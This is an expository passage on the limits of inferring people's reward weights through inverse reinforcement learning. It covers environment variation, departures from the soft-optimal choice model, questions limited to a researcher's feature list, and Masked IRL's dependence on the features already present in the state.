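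Varying the environment is easy in a robotics laboratory, where researchers can change an object's mass or starting position. It is harder to vary a city's tolls, and a driving simulator removes the danger that makes people careful. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one person while the environment changes by itself, as it constantly does in economics. But wages and fuel prices may change at the same time as a toll, and a driver may need weeks to learn what to expect from a new road. Until then, her choices reflect mistaken beliefs as well as preferences. Comparing different people avoids the wait but requires them to have the same reward weights, and we can't assume that two commuters do just because they use the same road.

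Rolland and colleagues also acknowledge that people don't follow the soft-optimal model. Their results extend to a wider family of random choice rules, but they leave open whether any of these describes people better. For the active algorithm with a fixed list of environments, demonstrators who depart from the assumed model add an error proportional to how far they fall short of optimal.

Questions are also limited to the features on the researcher's list. Suppose the courier likes to stop at a bakery in the valley. Hundreds of honest answers about minutes and kilometres could determine those two weights exactly, but the forecast for the valley route would still be wrong. The courier might also imagine details that the question leaves out, such as a quieter road for the longer trip, which would distort the estimated weights of the listed features.

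Open-ended instructions can do better, because the courier can mention the bakery. In Masked IRL, though, the language model can only mark numbers that are already in the state. If someone says "Don't spill on my notebook" and the state has no number for the notebook's position, the model can't express the request with any of its 19 marks. Someone would have to add the notebook's position to the state, then record demonstrations in which avoiding the notebook is different from avoiding the laptop.
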